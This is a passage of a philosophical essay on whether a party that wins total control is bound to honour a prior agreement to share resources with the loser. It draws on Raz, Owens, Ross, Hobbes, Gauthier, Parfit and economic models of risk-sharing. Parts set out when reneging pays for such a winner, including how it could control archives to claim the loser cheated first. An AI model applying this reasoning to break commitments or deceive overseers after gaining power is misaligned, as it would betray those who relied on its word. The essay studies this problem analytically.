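Assurance gives a utilitarian reasons to act only through its benefits, so utilitarianism can require A to give its word before the outcome and break it afterwards. This feature of utilitarianism is also behind Cholbi's dilemma, but it is a bigger problem for B.

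### A power to bind oneself

Joseph Raz thought that people can create obligations for themselves just by promising, and that they have this power because it is valuable to them. It lets them commit themselves to others, which makes cooperation possible. A promise gives the promisor a reason to keep it, along with what Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on most of the considerations against keeping it.

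Suppose A's advisers show that A could do far more good than B with the 5,000 units. On Raz's view, that fact might still not count, because A agreed to set aside considerations like it. The agreement was about nearly all resources from the beginning, so it is hard to see what A was setting aside if not stakes this large. This weakens the objection that nobody sets aside so much.

In *Promises as protected reasons*, Faggion (2025) argues that Raz never gave a convincing argument that promises work this way. She finds the basis for one in a late work of his, which says that the point of promising is to offer the promisee normative assurance that the promisor will keep the promise.

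Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, argues that a promise transfers authority. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to decide whether you must drive me, and I may want that right for its own sake. Owens doubts that promising exists to provide information about what people will do, because predictions can do that just as well. The transfer of authority is his explanation for why someone who promises to join tomorrow's demonstration has to turn up, while someone who only predicts, on good evidence, that he will join ought to warn the organizer if he changes his mind. On this account, A can't discharge its promise by giving B plenty of notice that it won't be paying.

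This theory suits a powerless loser better than the others do, because having authority over something is different from controlling it. Owens's example is a smoker who knows he won't manage to stop, yet still insists on his right to decide whether he smokes. B could likewise have a right to its share without being able to enforce it or expecting to get it. The theory requires that A meant to take on an obligation and told B so, that B accepted, and that B hasn't since released A.

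It does need a promise, however. Owens discusses Charles Fried's example, in which a man sells a house and mentions that he intends to build his own home on the lot next door. Years later he sells the lot to someone who puts up a gas station. Owens thinks the man did not necessarily wrong the buyer of the house if he was sincere and made no promise. A winner that had only announced its hopes for a future with room for everybody would be in the same position.

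Hume thought that nobody could create an obligation just by willing it, and compared the idea to transubstantiation. Owens replies that people have an interest in being able to acquire authority over what a promisor does, and that morality protects this interest. He admits that his theory will worry anyone who hopes to explain rights and obligations in other terms, because the interest is itself an interest in having a right. If A, the winner, is a consequentialist, it could accept that B has this interest and still ask why it is worth 5,000 units. The theory helps B only if A treats the promise as having given the decision to B, because if A weighs B's authority as just one more good, other goods will outweigh it.

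### When no promisee is left

Critics of utilitarianism often test such theories with a promise made on a desert island to someone who then dies. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it would disappoint no one and damage no one's trust. In Ross's version, two men are dying alone together, and one has promised to do something for the other before dying. Ross thought that anyone who believed the promise had lapsed couldn't have reflected on what a promise is.

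For A, the death in this example matters much more than the secrecy. If A hid its refusal from the rest of the universe, B's members would still be there to claim their share. But suppose B has died out by the time the share is due. Its members can no longer be disappointed, so assurance theories have no interest left to protect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports James S. Taylor's objection that theories like Owens's have a similar problem, since the dead can't exercise authority either. Perhaps B made its demand when it accepted the promise, and only B could have withdrawn it. That would explain why death doesn't release A, but only if a claim can outlast everyone who held it.

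Under a practice theory, a reason to keep promises about what will happen after people die can be that living people benefit from being able to rely on them. This reason applies only while there are people left who would benefit.

What A could still do for B also depends on what B wanted. If B was a group of deep ecologists, A could set aside 5,000 units of wilderness even if none of them were still alive. If B wanted the resources only for its members to enjoy, A could do nothing for B once they were all dead.

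The desert-island case is good evidence that a promise can matter apart from anyone's reaction to it. It is weaker evidence of how much a promise matters, because the promises we imagine in such cases, like taking a letter to someone's family, usually require very little sacrifice.

### A thousand units against a thousand and one

To consider how much weight a promise carries, Ross imagined a case where keeping one would produce 1,000 units of good for the person it was made to, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. The two acts are otherwise equally good. Ross didn't think it self-evident that we should break the promise. He thought only a much greater difference would justify that, because "a promise is a promise".

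Utilitarians reply that the acts are never otherwise equal, since every broken promise weakens trust. Ross answered with a case in which the gain from breaking the promise slightly exceeds that damage. A utilitarian would then have to break the promise, and Ross thought this still treated promises too lightly. The utilitarian reply is even weaker in A's case, since after a total victory there may be hardly any trust left to damage.

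The table applies Ross's comparison to a winner with linear values. The last column gives the minimum weight A must put on its promise, per unit promised, for sharing to be at least as good as keeping everything.

| How good A thinks B's use is, compared with its own | Good done if B gets the 5,000 units | Good done if A keeps them | Weight the promise needs, per unit promised |
|---|---|---|---|
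| 99.9% | 4,995 | 5,000 | 0.001 |
| 95% | 4,750 | 5,000 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Worthless | 0 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Half as bad as A's is good | −2,500 | 5,000 | 1.5 |

The first row is close to Ross's own ratio, so multiplying the stakes doesn't by itself make the case different from his. If a promise carries more weight the more it promises, the size of the share cancels out, and what matters is how much worse A thinks B's projects are. But if every promise has the same fixed weight, a large enough share will outweigh it.

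Ross's remarks support the first view but don't settle the matter. He says that doing good takes priority over keeping a promise only when the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. The good A could do by keeping everything may be very great, but a promise of half of all resources is not trivial. Ross offers no formula for comparing the two, and thinks people must rely on careful but fallible judgment. In the second row, it seems the promise should easily outweigh the good A could do by breaking it. In the last two rows, the promise would have to count for at least as much as all the good A could do with the resources, and even someone who took promises very seriously might doubt that it does.

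Even if A is right to break the promise, it can't simply keep everything. Ross thought that a person who justifiably breaks a promise should feel compunction and must somehow make it up to the promisee. A may also owe B something out of gratitude for the protection and peace that the agreement provided. Ross doesn't say how much these duties require, but they make it much harder to defend giving B nothing than giving B less than half.

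A also couldn't substitute something it considers better for B. Ross considers a version of his example in which the extra unit of good would go to the promisee himself. He still thinks so small a gain wouldn't justify breaking the promise, because the duty is to provide the particular thing promised. If A promised resources that B would control, but instead gives B's members lives that A considers happier, A hasn't kept its promise.

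### What would release the winner

B can release A by consenting. On Owens's theory this follows from B's authority, because a right to require A to keep the promise would be worth less if B couldn't also waive it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks that a person's acceptance of a promise must be free from force, manipulation and deception, and the same should apply to a release. A valid release is therefore hard to obtain after a total victory, because B's members depend on A for everything they have. A waiver signed by people who were afraid to refuse would be invalid, and a few cooperative leaders could not plausibly give up what belongs to everyone else in B.

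A might say that it signed under duress, because it was terrified of losing. Hume compares a badly wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon with a man who promises money to a robber. Both act from fear, but we think only the first has to pay. Hume thinks this is because enforcing the surgeon's bargain serves the public interest and enforcing the robber's doesn't. A's fear of losing an open contest looks like the wounded man's fear. If B had threatened to attack unless A signed, A's promise would be more like the one made to the robber. But rivals are usually a danger to each other, and if that were enough to void an agreement, no peace treaty would bind anyone. To void this one, A would have to show that B created or increased the danger in order to extract the promise.

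Some mistakes prevent a promise from being made. Owens borrows a case in which a man goes through a wedding ceremony with an old flame, believing that it is a rehearsal and that she is standing in for his fiancée. He hasn't promised to stay married to her. But a person can know that he is making a promise without knowing everything it will involve, so A can't get out of its promise merely because 5,000 units turned out to be more than it had imagined.

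A has a better excuse if B deceived it. Suppose B faked its strength, so that A believed the odds were even when A's chance of winning was really 99%. If A had known, it would have insisted on at least 9,120 of the 10,000 units. A could reasonably treat the even split as void, though an honest bargain could still have given B up to 880. A's own deception is no excuse, because, as Hume points out, someone who secretly intends to break his promise has still made it.

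### Why "we won" is not a change of circumstances

Changed circumstances can release a promisor. Hume thought extreme need suspends the ordinary rules of justice, as when shipwrecked people grab whatever will keep them afloat. If a disaster destroyed almost everything and A's members would starve without B's share, A could reasonably ask to be excused. But a winner that shares as agreed still has 5,000 units, which is 500 times what it had when it signed.

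Under Thomas Hobbes's test for excuses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, A's victory doesn't excuse it from the agreement. Hobbes required an excuse to come from something that happened after the agreement, and added that what couldn't stop a man from promising shouldn't stop him from performing. The victory is new and changes almost everything about A's position. But A promised despite knowing that it might win, that it would then be much stronger than B, and that it would wish it had promised less.

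The agreement's only purpose was to set out what should happen when somebody won. If winning cancelled the winner's obligation to share, the obligation would end as soon as it applied, and the agreement would never bind anyone. An insurer would be making the same mistake if it refused to pay a fire claim because there had been a fire.

In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2004) explains why it can be rational to give up the right to change one's mind. In his example, rescuers can save either your leg or a stranger's life. Once they start saving the stranger, stopping would be dangerous, so they need to know that your consent is final. You could rationally tell them to continue even if you later change your mind. Each side in an agreement to share needs the same final commitment from the other, because the loser can't go back and protect itself another way once the outcome is known.

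B can't easily rely on Hobbes, because he also thought that promises bind people through their fear of the consequences of breaking them. Someone can accept his test for excuses without accepting that theory. But a winner that does accept the theory needs no excuse if it no longer has to fear those consequences.

### Promising to enable a wrong

If A has a totalizing view, its most serious ground for release is that sharing would help B do something terrible. Cholbi gives the example of a contract killer, whose promise to kill his target gives him no duty to do so, even though he knew what the job involved when he took it. Hobbes's test can't rule out this excuse, because the excuse concerns whether there was ever a valid promise to perform.

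A winner could abuse this excuse by calling everything it dislikes a wrong. Believing that B will waste its share is not enough to release A from the agreement. Owens says that someone you promised a lift can demand it for good or bad reasons, and B can presumably do the same with its share, as long as its plans harm nobody else. If B intends to create beings and torture them, A has a strong case for withholding at least the resources B would use for that. Ross thought the duty not to injure others was more stringent than the duty to do good.

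Most cases will be harder than these. If the animal welfarists in Tomasik's example win, keeping their word to the deep ecologists means not helping 40% of the animals suffering in the wild, even though they could. Unlike the killer, though, they would not be causing the suffering. They also knew exactly what they were promising when they signed, and the ecologists gave up a 50% chance of protecting everything in return.

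If they believed that nobody may ever tolerate such suffering for the sake of an agreement, they shouldn't have signed. They might still be right to withhold the ecologists' share, but they would have wronged the ecologists by accepting protection in exchange for a promise they thought nobody could validly make. They would owe the ecologists some reparation, in whatever form they could provide without doing wrong.

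### A value system with no place for promises

These arguments may not persuade A. Suppose it cares only about the total amount of pleasure, or only about the glory of its god, and gives no weight to having promised. Does the promise still give it a reason to share?

Bernard Williams holds that a person has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning from his existing motivations could move him to do it. These motivations include loyalties, commitments and habits of judgment as well as desires, and sound reasoning can correct mistakes and uncover commitments he had overlooked. If A's members despise liars and have never noticed that reneging would make liars of them, Williams can agree that they have a reason to share. But if sound reasoning from A's values could not lead it to share, then on his view the promise gives A no reason to do so, however badly B's members think of A.

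Parfit thought that facts about what is worth doing or achieving give us reasons to act, and also reasons to have our aims and desires. In his example, a patient who doesn't know that walnuts would kill him already has a reason not to eat them. Williams could agree about most patients, since they want to stay alive. He and Parfit would disagree about a patient who wouldn't care about dying even after careful thought. Parfit would say that this patient may still have a reason to avoid walnuts. On his view, A's promise could likewise be a reason for A to share even if A's values gave the promise no weight.

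Parfit's view needs a further argument, like Ross's or Raz's, to show that promises provide reasons. Even if such an argument succeeds, it shows only that A is making a mistake, not that A has a reason by its own standards or will correct the mistake. A reason that A can't recognize therefore doesn't help predict A's behaviour.

A system like this may not have been able to make a promise in the first place. Owens holds that promising means communicating an intention to take on an obligation. If A thinks that saying "I promise" never creates an obligation, it can't have intended to take one on when it signed. It may have been making a prediction, which is roughly how Peter Singer understands an act-utilitarian's promise. In that case A had to be sincere and reasonable, and to warn B if its plans changed, but it never undertook to hand over 5,000 units. Otherwise, A got the benefits of a promise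 dishonestly, by letting B believe it was making an ordinary one, and B has the claim of someone who was cheated.

B should ask before signing whether A accepts that its word could bind it even when breaking it would do more good. Ross admitted that he couldn't prove that promises bind if a reader didn't already see it, and could only ask that reader to think again. Once A has won, B can do little more than ask A to do the same.

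## Checking what reputation is still worth to the winner

A winner that doesn't care that it made a promise may still want others to believe its next one. Hume's farmer keeps his word because he will need his neighbour again at the next harvest. A has the same motive if it expects future dealings in which it would benefit from being trusted.

Three quantities decide whether this motive is strong enough. G is what A gains at once by reneging, and v is how much better off A would be in each later period if others trusted it than if they didn't. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the worth today of a gain one period away, as a fraction of the same gain now. If A reneges, it collects G and then loses v in every later period. Those losses are worth v × (d + d² + d³ + …) today, which adds up to v × d/(1 − d). So A's reputation justifies paying only if

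G ≤ v × d/(1 − d).

For a winner with linear values, G is the 5,000 units it owes. If d is 0.95, then d/(1 − d) is 19, and v has to be at least 5,000/19, or about 263 units a period. Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, interprets d as the probability that there will be another round. On that interpretation, A should expect 19 further rounds. If A thinks the present round has a 50% chance of being the last, v must be at least 5,000, while at d = 0.99 about 51 is enough.

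Patience doesn't help if v is zero. *Covenants and reputations* (Vanderschraaf, 2007) describes a model in which people refuse to deal with anyone who has cheated. The cheat then has to work alone, which the model assumes is worse than cooperating. But A already holds nearly everything and can work alone comfortably. If nobody else has anything that A wants and can't simply take, being trusted adds nothing, and A would have no reputational reason to hand over even one unit.

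If A values resources logarithmically, a smaller benefit from reputation is enough to make keeping the agreement worthwhile. Reneging then gains A only 0.30 on its own scale, so at d = 0.95 a v of 0.016 per period would be enough, roughly what a 4% increase in its resources would add. A winner with no future partners still gets less than that from its reputation.

Ord suggests that people who trade across moral views can check up on each other and call off the deal if either side stops complying. This turns a one-off temptation to cheat into a repeated game of unknown length, which gives both sides a reason to continue. That works for a friend's promise to stay vegetarian, but not for an agreement to share, because the winner hands over the share only once and the loser has nothing left to call off.

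### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) has a character called the Foole argue that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so is to one's advantage. The Foole thinks this is especially true when the gain would let a man ignore both the reproaches and "the power of other men", and one of his examples is winning a kingdom. Hobbes's reply covers only agreements that one side has already carried out or that somebody can enforce. A's agreement is of the first kind if B has kept the peace because of it.

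Hobbes replies that nobody can survive a state of war by his own strength, so everyone needs allies. A man who openly thinks it reasonable to cheat the people who help him can find a place among them only if they make a mistake, and he can't sensibly count on that. If he cheats and luck saves him, he was still unreasonable to try.

That is a good answer to someone who is thinking of cheating to gain power. But A has already survived and no longer needs confederates. It also isn't gambling, because it knows who won before it has to decide whether to share. Hobbes gives two reasons against seizing a kingdom by breach of faith: nobody can reasonably expect to succeed, and success teaches others to do the same. The first reason doesn't apply to a winner that won fairly and is only now thinking of reneging, but the second still applies if anyone is left who could learn from the winner's example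 and act on it.

Other parts of *Leviathan* help B less. Hobbes writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He also argues that any agreements a ruler made separately with his future subjects are void once he is sovereign. His reasons are that the ruler then acts in their name and that no judge stands above them all to decide whether he has broken his word. The first reason may not apply to B, which never authorized A to act in its name, but B also has no judge to appeal to.

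Vanderschraaf thinks the reply to the Foole is most naturally read as a claim about a repeated game in which everyone cooperates with people who have never cheated and no one else. If further rounds are likely enough, the Foole loses more by cheating than he gains. But this works only if other people really do respond that way, which Hobbes never shows. If they cooperated with everybody, the Foole could keep cheating them, and if they cooperated with nobody, he would have no reputation to protect. So even when future trust is valuable enough to satisfy the inequality, A has a reason to keep the agreement only if others will treat it differently because of what it did to B.

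The philosophers Gregory Kavka and Brian Skyrms found a further problem. Suppose everyone knows that there can be at most a million rounds. In the millionth, nobody has a future to protect, so everyone cheats. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument assumes that everyone is rational and knows the limit, and that everyone knows this about the others. Real communities seldom meet these conditions, but a contest that everyone expects to end in total victory comes closer than most dealings do. A may not be sure that the last round has come, which helps B.

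Vanderschraaf also discusses the shepherd in Plato's *Republic* who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take his throne. The ring didn't make him invulnerable, so a blind assassin with good hearing might still have caught him. A has the opposite advantage, since people can see exactly what it does but can't hurt it. One of Vanderschraaf's replies to an invisible cheat is that his power to hide may not last, and B can similarly tell A that A's safety may not last.

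Lovett defends Hobbes differently in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*. He accepts that the reply looks wrong if it is read as claiming that each breach is imprudent, and suggests reading it instead as an unfinished claim that it is prudent to bind oneself. That defence doesn't rely on A's future dealings, and it succeeds or fails with the case for being trustworthy.

### What a lucky partner will give

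Economists have worked out more exactly when the fortunate will share with the unfortunate if nobody can make them. Poor farming households often insure one another informally, with those who have a good harvest helping those who have a bad one. *Reciprocity Without Commitment* (Coate and Ravallion, 1993) derives the best arrangement that two self-interested households could sustain just by dealing with each other repeatedly. *Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) finds that sufficiently patient people should end up sharing their risks fully, while less patient people will always share them only in part.

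Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, set out the lucky household's choice. It compares what it would give up now with the future insurance it would lose by refusing, plus any direct penalty, such as a scolding from the village council. If the full payment would cost more than that, the household pays less, and at the limit it is indifferent between paying and leaving the arrangement. (Other researchers have tested such models in villages and laboratories.)

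*Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment* (Charness and Genicot, 2008) describes a simple version in which chance gives one of two people a windfall in every period. Suppose A and B have logarithmic values (base 10) and face a new contest each period at even odds. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. Splitting the units evenly lowers the current winner's value by 0.30 but raises its expected value by 1.70 in every later period, because it may lose the next contest. The table shows the most that the winner would hand over if refusing would end the sharing for good.

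| Chance of another contest after this one | Most the winner would hand over |
|---|---|
| 15% or more | 5,000 (an even split) |
| 5% | about 1,740 |
| 1% | about 280 |
| 0.1% | about 13 |
| None | 0 |

These winners are entirely selfish, but a 15% chance of facing the gamble again is enough to make them share equally, because they might lose next time.

A permanent victory removes that prospect. Ligon and colleagues assume that any distribution of luck can follow any other, and add that it would be enough if each could eventually recur. Neither condition holds once A has won for good. A may expect to exist for millions more periods, but it expects to be the rich party in all of them. It has nothing to gain from future sharing and no council can penalize it, so the model predicts that it will hand over nothing.

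Political parties are a closer comparison than farmers. In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul model two parties that divide a fixed pie in every period. The party in power has the final say over the split, and power shifts between them by chance. In the published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the ruling party's share depends on its present strength and on whether it has been even stronger since it last took office. A party can gain from restraint because it may be out of power later, but it would no longer have that reason if it could abolish elections.

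Wealth also weakens the motive. Ligon and colleagues cite a result by Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff that a good enough way of saving can undo any such arrangement not backed by direct penalties, because someone with savings can insure himself. Ligon and colleagues thought such savings unrealistic in most villages, but they are quite realistic for A, which can set aside part of its 10,000 units against almost any misfortune except losing control of those reserves.

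In their model, a household is willing to give more today because it can then expect to receive more later. B can't offer A this kind of repayment, because B has lost and owns almost nothing except what A decides to give it. Bell, Gersbach and Haller (2024) point out in *Mutual Insurance in the Village and Beyond* that even when sharing could sustain itself, everyone keeping their own income is always a possible outcome.

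### Who might still be watching

Forethought warned that the threat of a damaged reputation stops working once one side can take nearly everything. It argues that repeated dealings could keep great powers to an agreement only if each can observe the other's strength, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. Keeping the parties balanced in this way is a matter for the terms of the agreement, but after a total victory the balance is already gone.

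This seems right about B, but A may have to deal with others. They give A a reason to keep the agreement only if they could find out that A had broken it, could respond in a way that matters to A, and would do so because of the breach.

*Factions within the winner* are the best placed to find out whether it keeps the agreement, since some of their members would have to carry out the transfer or cancel it. They can respond by working less, hiding resources or conspiring against the leadership. They may have good reason to, because the same leaders will have made promises to many of them, about their share of the winnings or about limits on the leaders' power. A loss of 263 units a period is about 2.6% of everything A controls, and suspicion between leaders and members could plausibly cause a loss that large.

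But people often keep their promises to insiders while cheating outsiders, so A's members need not take A's treatment of B as a warning. Some of them would get part of B's share if A kept it, and those who think B's values are evil might trust their leaders less for honoring the agreement. If A is a single agent, or its members have no power of their own, A has no internal audience whose trust it needs.

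*Allies* who helped A to win will also notice a breach, and can respond while they still have some strength. They might conclude only that A keeps its promises to those who can hurt it, which is enough for them while they remain strong. The breach would matter more to them if A later asked them to disarm, since they would then be in B's position. Allies can also join in the breach. Bold and Dercon (2009), in *Contract Design in Insurance Groups*, report a point from Garance Genicot and Debraj Ray: an insurance agreement that no single member would gain by leaving may still fail, because several members can leave together and go on insuring one another. Similarly, A and its allies could divide B's 5,000 units among themselves and still keep their promises to one another.

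*Successors* will know what happened if A leaves them honest records. They can't punish A once it has gone, but they can dismantle whatever it wanted to last. Ligon and colleagues model households as living for ever, on the assumption that they continue through their children, and most value systems presumably care about the distant future too. Hobbes's warning about teaching others to seize power therefore applies here. But it is doubtful that A's example would change how its successors behave. A successor strong enough to ignore A's wishes would have much the same reasons to do so as A now has to ignore B's, whether or not A had kept its agreement with B.

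*Later rivals* might come from a breakaway region, or from a recovered B. If they know that A reneged, they may fight to the end instead of accepting its terms. In the earlier example, a destructive contest between A and B would have wasted 2,000 units. Even if A captured the whole saving each time, it would have to expect its reputation to prevent two and a half such contests to make up for giving B 5,000 units, and more if the contests lay far in the future. Giving B those units would also create a rival as strong as A. A winner worried about future rivals might prefer to use the 5,000 units to prevent any from arising.

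*Distant civilizations*, if there are any, could be out of A's reach and have a great deal to offer. But to hold the breach against A, they would have to learn that A had made a promise and that B hadn't broken the agreement first. Their response would also be slow. If it took an extra 100 periods to start affecting A, the required v at d = 0.95 would rise from 263 to about 44,000 units a period, more than four times everything A owns. The delay matters little if A is extremely patient. At d = 0.9999, it raises the required v by only about 1%.

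A can interfere with what most of these audiences know. In *Covenants and reputations*, Vanderschraaf shows that reputation can make people keep agreements if everyone knows who has cheated, and knows that everyone else knows it. He also simulates a community whose members can only communicate privately, and there reputation fails to deter cheating. A total winner probably controls the archives and most channels of communication, so it could claim that B had cheated first. It would struggle to deceive the officials who cancelled the transfer, but could deceive their grandchildren much more easily.

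### How likely an audience has to be

A may think such an audience is unlikely but possible. If the probability that somebody would notice and respond is *p*, A's expected loss from reneging is *p* times as large, so the required v must be divided by *p*. The 263 units a period become about 2,630 if *p* is 10% and about 26,300 if it is 1%. The latter is more than anyone could take from a winner that owns 10,000. Only an audience with new resources to offer, such as a civilization far richer than A, could make a probability that small matter.

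If the audience can only take what A already has, A's possible loss is limited. Suppose the audience would leave A alone if A shared as agreed, but would immediately reduce A to a single unit if A didn't. The table gives the lowest probability that such an audience exists at which A does at least as well by sharing.

| Share promised to B | Linear winner | Logarithmic winner |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 7.5% |
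| A tenth | 10% | 1.1% |
| A hundredth | 1% | 0.11% |

A linear winner would therefore hand over half only if it thought there was at least a 50% chance that someone was waiting to ruin it. A logarithmic winner that had promised a hundredth would hand it over if the chance were about 1 in 900. These figures make B's case look stronger than it is, because they assume the harshest possible punishment. A milder punishment would have to be more likely to persuade the winner to share.

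An audience gives A reason to keep the agreement only to the extent that it is likelier to punish reneging than to punish keeping it. A's hardliners might revolt if it kept the agreement, and a distant civilization might despise B as A does. If A sees a 3% chance of ruin for reneging and a 2% chance of ruin for keeping the agreement, the 2% cancels most of its reason to keep it. If A has no idea which is likelier, the possibility of an audience gives it no reason either way. The same is true of fantastically rich civilizations that are very unlikely to exist, since A can as easily imagine one that rewards conquerors as one that rewards honesty.

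B can reply that A is a poor judge of *p*, because A gains by believing that nobody is left to object, and anyone secretly preparing to object has reason to keep quiet. So A should be more cautious than its first estimate suggests. But a cautious winner can announce that it intends to transfer the 5,000 units, delay while it looks for anyone who might respond, and keep the units if it finds nobody.

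## Checking whether being trustworthy makes it rational to keep the last promise

A winner that has searched for an audience and found none has no reputation left to protect. But when the two sides signed, B had to judge A's character as well as its reputation. An agent that others judge trustworthy gets offers of agreement that a cheat would not. The philosopher David Gauthier thought this advantage makes it rational to keep one's word even at a loss. If he was right, the trustworthiness that helped A get the agreement also gives it reason to hand over 5,000 units when nobody is watching.

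### How being trustworthy could pay

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what it expects will best serve its aims, so it keeps an agreement only when it expects that to serve them best. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with other constrained maximizers, even when breaking them would serve its aims better. To avoid being exploited, it stops cooperating with anyone it expects to cheat.

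Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, reconstructs the argument for agents who can read each other perfectly. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Others can tell which disposition an agent has.
2. They will cooperate with a constrained maximizer if they are constrained themselves, but nobody will cooperate with a straightforward one.
3. So an agent can expect to do better by being constrained.
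4. A disposition is rational if having it serves the agent's aims best.
5. An act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition.
6. So a constrained maximizer acts rationally in keeping an agreement, even when breaking it would serve its aims better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) illustrates the first half with a prisoner's dilemma. Two people each get 2 if both keep an agreement and 1 if both break it, while someone who cheats an honest partner gets 3 and leaves the partner with 0. If people can tell each other's dispositions, two constrained maximizers get 2 each, and people in any other pairing get 1 each. A constrained maximizer therefore never does worse than an unconstrained one and sometimes does better.

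Real agents are harder to read, so Gauthier assumed only that they are translucent, which means others can tell better than chance, but not infallibly, whether they will keep their word. Constrained maximizers then sometimes fail to recognize each other, and cheats sometimes fool them. If nearly everyone is constrained, Gauthier's condition for constraint to be rational is that the chance of two constrained maximizers recognizing each other, divided by the chance of a cheat fooling one, exceeds the gain from cheating divided by the gain from cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cheating yields 2 more than mutual failure and cooperating yields 1 more, so constrained maximizers must recognize each other more than twice as often as cheats fool them.

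The condition is much easier to meet in the running example. Suppose B keeps its word, signs only if it expects A to share after winning, and predicts correctly whether A would share with probability *a*. If A would share, B signs with probability *a*, and signing raises A's expected value from 2.0 to 3.70. A's overall expected value is therefore 2.0 + 1.70*a*. If A would renege, B signs only when it predicts wrongly, with probability 1 − *a*. A then gets 4.0 if it wins and keeps everything, and 3.70 if it loses and B shares, for an average of 3.85. A's overall expected value is therefore 2.0 + 1.85(1 − *a*). Being disposed to share is better for A if *a* is above about 0.52.

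So B needs to be only slightly better than chance at telling whether the other side would renege. Reneging adds little here because a side with logarithmic values wants the agreement mainly as insurance against losing, and it loses that insurance if B expects it to renege and refuses to sign. The table repeats the calculation for other values. In the two linear cases, the alternative to signing is the contest that destroys 20% of all resources.

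| A's values | Gain from an agreement A would keep | Gain from an agreement A would break | How often B must read A correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable at 1,000 units | 499.5 | 499.5 | 50% |
| Diminishing (logarithmic) | 1.70 | 1.85 | 52% |
| Linear | 1,000 | 3,500 | 78% |
| Linear, with rival use at −0.5 a unit | 500 | 4,250 | 89% |

The more a system would gain by breaking the agreement, the more accurately B must judge whether it is trustworthy. Being trustworthy is therefore least likely to benefit a system in the cases where B most needs it to be.

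These figures assume that B recognizes promise-keepers and renegers equally well. If B would trust 90% of promise-keepers but also 85% of renegers, an A with logarithmic utility would do slightly better as a reneger. Keeping the promise is also harder to justify when few potential partners keep their word. If only one in a hundred does, a promise-keeper with logarithmic utility has to be recognized almost ten times as often as a reneger passes for one, because it will often sign with partners who cheat it.

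B must also identify the right disposition. Mintoff points out that the argument compares only two of many possible dispositions. A might be disposed to keep every promise except one whose breach would leave it in control of everything. In small dealings, A would then look just like an agent that keeps every promise. If B can detect the exception, it won't sign, so A does better without the exception, but if B can't detect it, A loses nothing by having it.

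It is also unclear how two constrained maximizers ever start cooperating, since each cooperates only if it expects the other to. Mintoff discusses a suggestion by Richmond Campbell that each look for a readiness in the other to return cooperation when moving second. B needs to find that readiness in A, because the winner always moves second. By the time A has to share, B has already kept the peace and taken the risk of having to share with A.

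### Parfit's bombs and coconuts

The argument so far concerns the disposition A should have when it signs. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit accepts that it may be best for us to be trustworthy, and rational to make ourselves trustworthy. But he denies that this makes it rational to act on that disposition later.

Parfit first notes that it would be better still to seem trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat. Gauthier originally answered that we are too translucent to manage this. He later gave up that claim and argued that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would outweigh the drawbacks. Parfit asks what those benefits could be, apart from peace of mind and a good conscience, for someone who can get away with insincerity. He thinks Gauthier needs the assumption that we are too translucent, and he grants it for the sake of argument.

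Parfit then tests whether it is rational to act on a disposition that it is rational to have. He imagines that you and he are alone on a desert island and can read each other perfectly. You try to make him your slave by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. His only way to stay free is to become someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow you both up unless he gives you a coconut. Parfit asks whether he should refuse.

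Gauthier's earliest principle was that acting on a disposition is rational if the agent acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make their life go better. Parfit's belief was reasonable, so the principle implies that he should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this.

He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made their life go better. The fatal threat removes that reason, so Parfit may hand over the coconut. But suppose that ignoring threats once saved Parfit's life. Then acquiring the disposition has been good for him overall, and the revised principle again implies that he should ignore the threat and die. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. He sees no reason to be faithful to a disposition just because it was once useful.

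Gauthier could fall back on a third principle, which requires the agent to have reason to believe that having the disposition is making their life go better now. This gives a sensible answer about the coconut, but it undermines the case for keeping promises. Gauthier would have to show that being trustworthy benefits people at the moment they keep their agreements, and Parfit thinks Gauthier shows at most that it benefits them while they are *negotiating* agreements. The two sometimes overlap, because a person keeping one agreement is negotiating another. But someone who could break a promise secretly and quickly would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to do it.

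| Acting on a disposition is rational if... | Should Parfit refuse the coconut? | Should A pay? |
|---|---|---|
| the agent reasonably expected to gain by acquiring it | Yes | Yes |
| the agent has reason to think that acquiring it was beneficial overall | Only if it has already done him more good than dying will do harm | Only if A would be worse off had it never been trustworthy |
| having it now is beneficial | No | Only if A still needs to be trusted |

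A has no further agreements to make, so the third principle gives it no reason to keep this one. It doesn't even need to hide breaking the agreement, since nobody who finds out can do anything about it.

The second principle looks more promising for B because A did gain protection from the agreement, but A's trustworthiness will still have left it worse off if it pays, unless the agreement affected who won. If A had been untrustworthy, B wouldn't have signed, and A would now have 10,000 units and owe nothing. The comparison is different if the agreement prevented a war. Without it, A would have fought and ended up with either 8,000 units or almost nothing, compared with 5,000 after paying. In that case, A's trustworthiness has been worth having if A still thinks the war could have gone either way, but not if A is sure that it would have won.

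### Acts as side effects

Parfit's other case comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he opens his safe. Even if the man gives in, the robber may kill them all to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, seeing that threats no longer work, prepares to leave. Meanwhile, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

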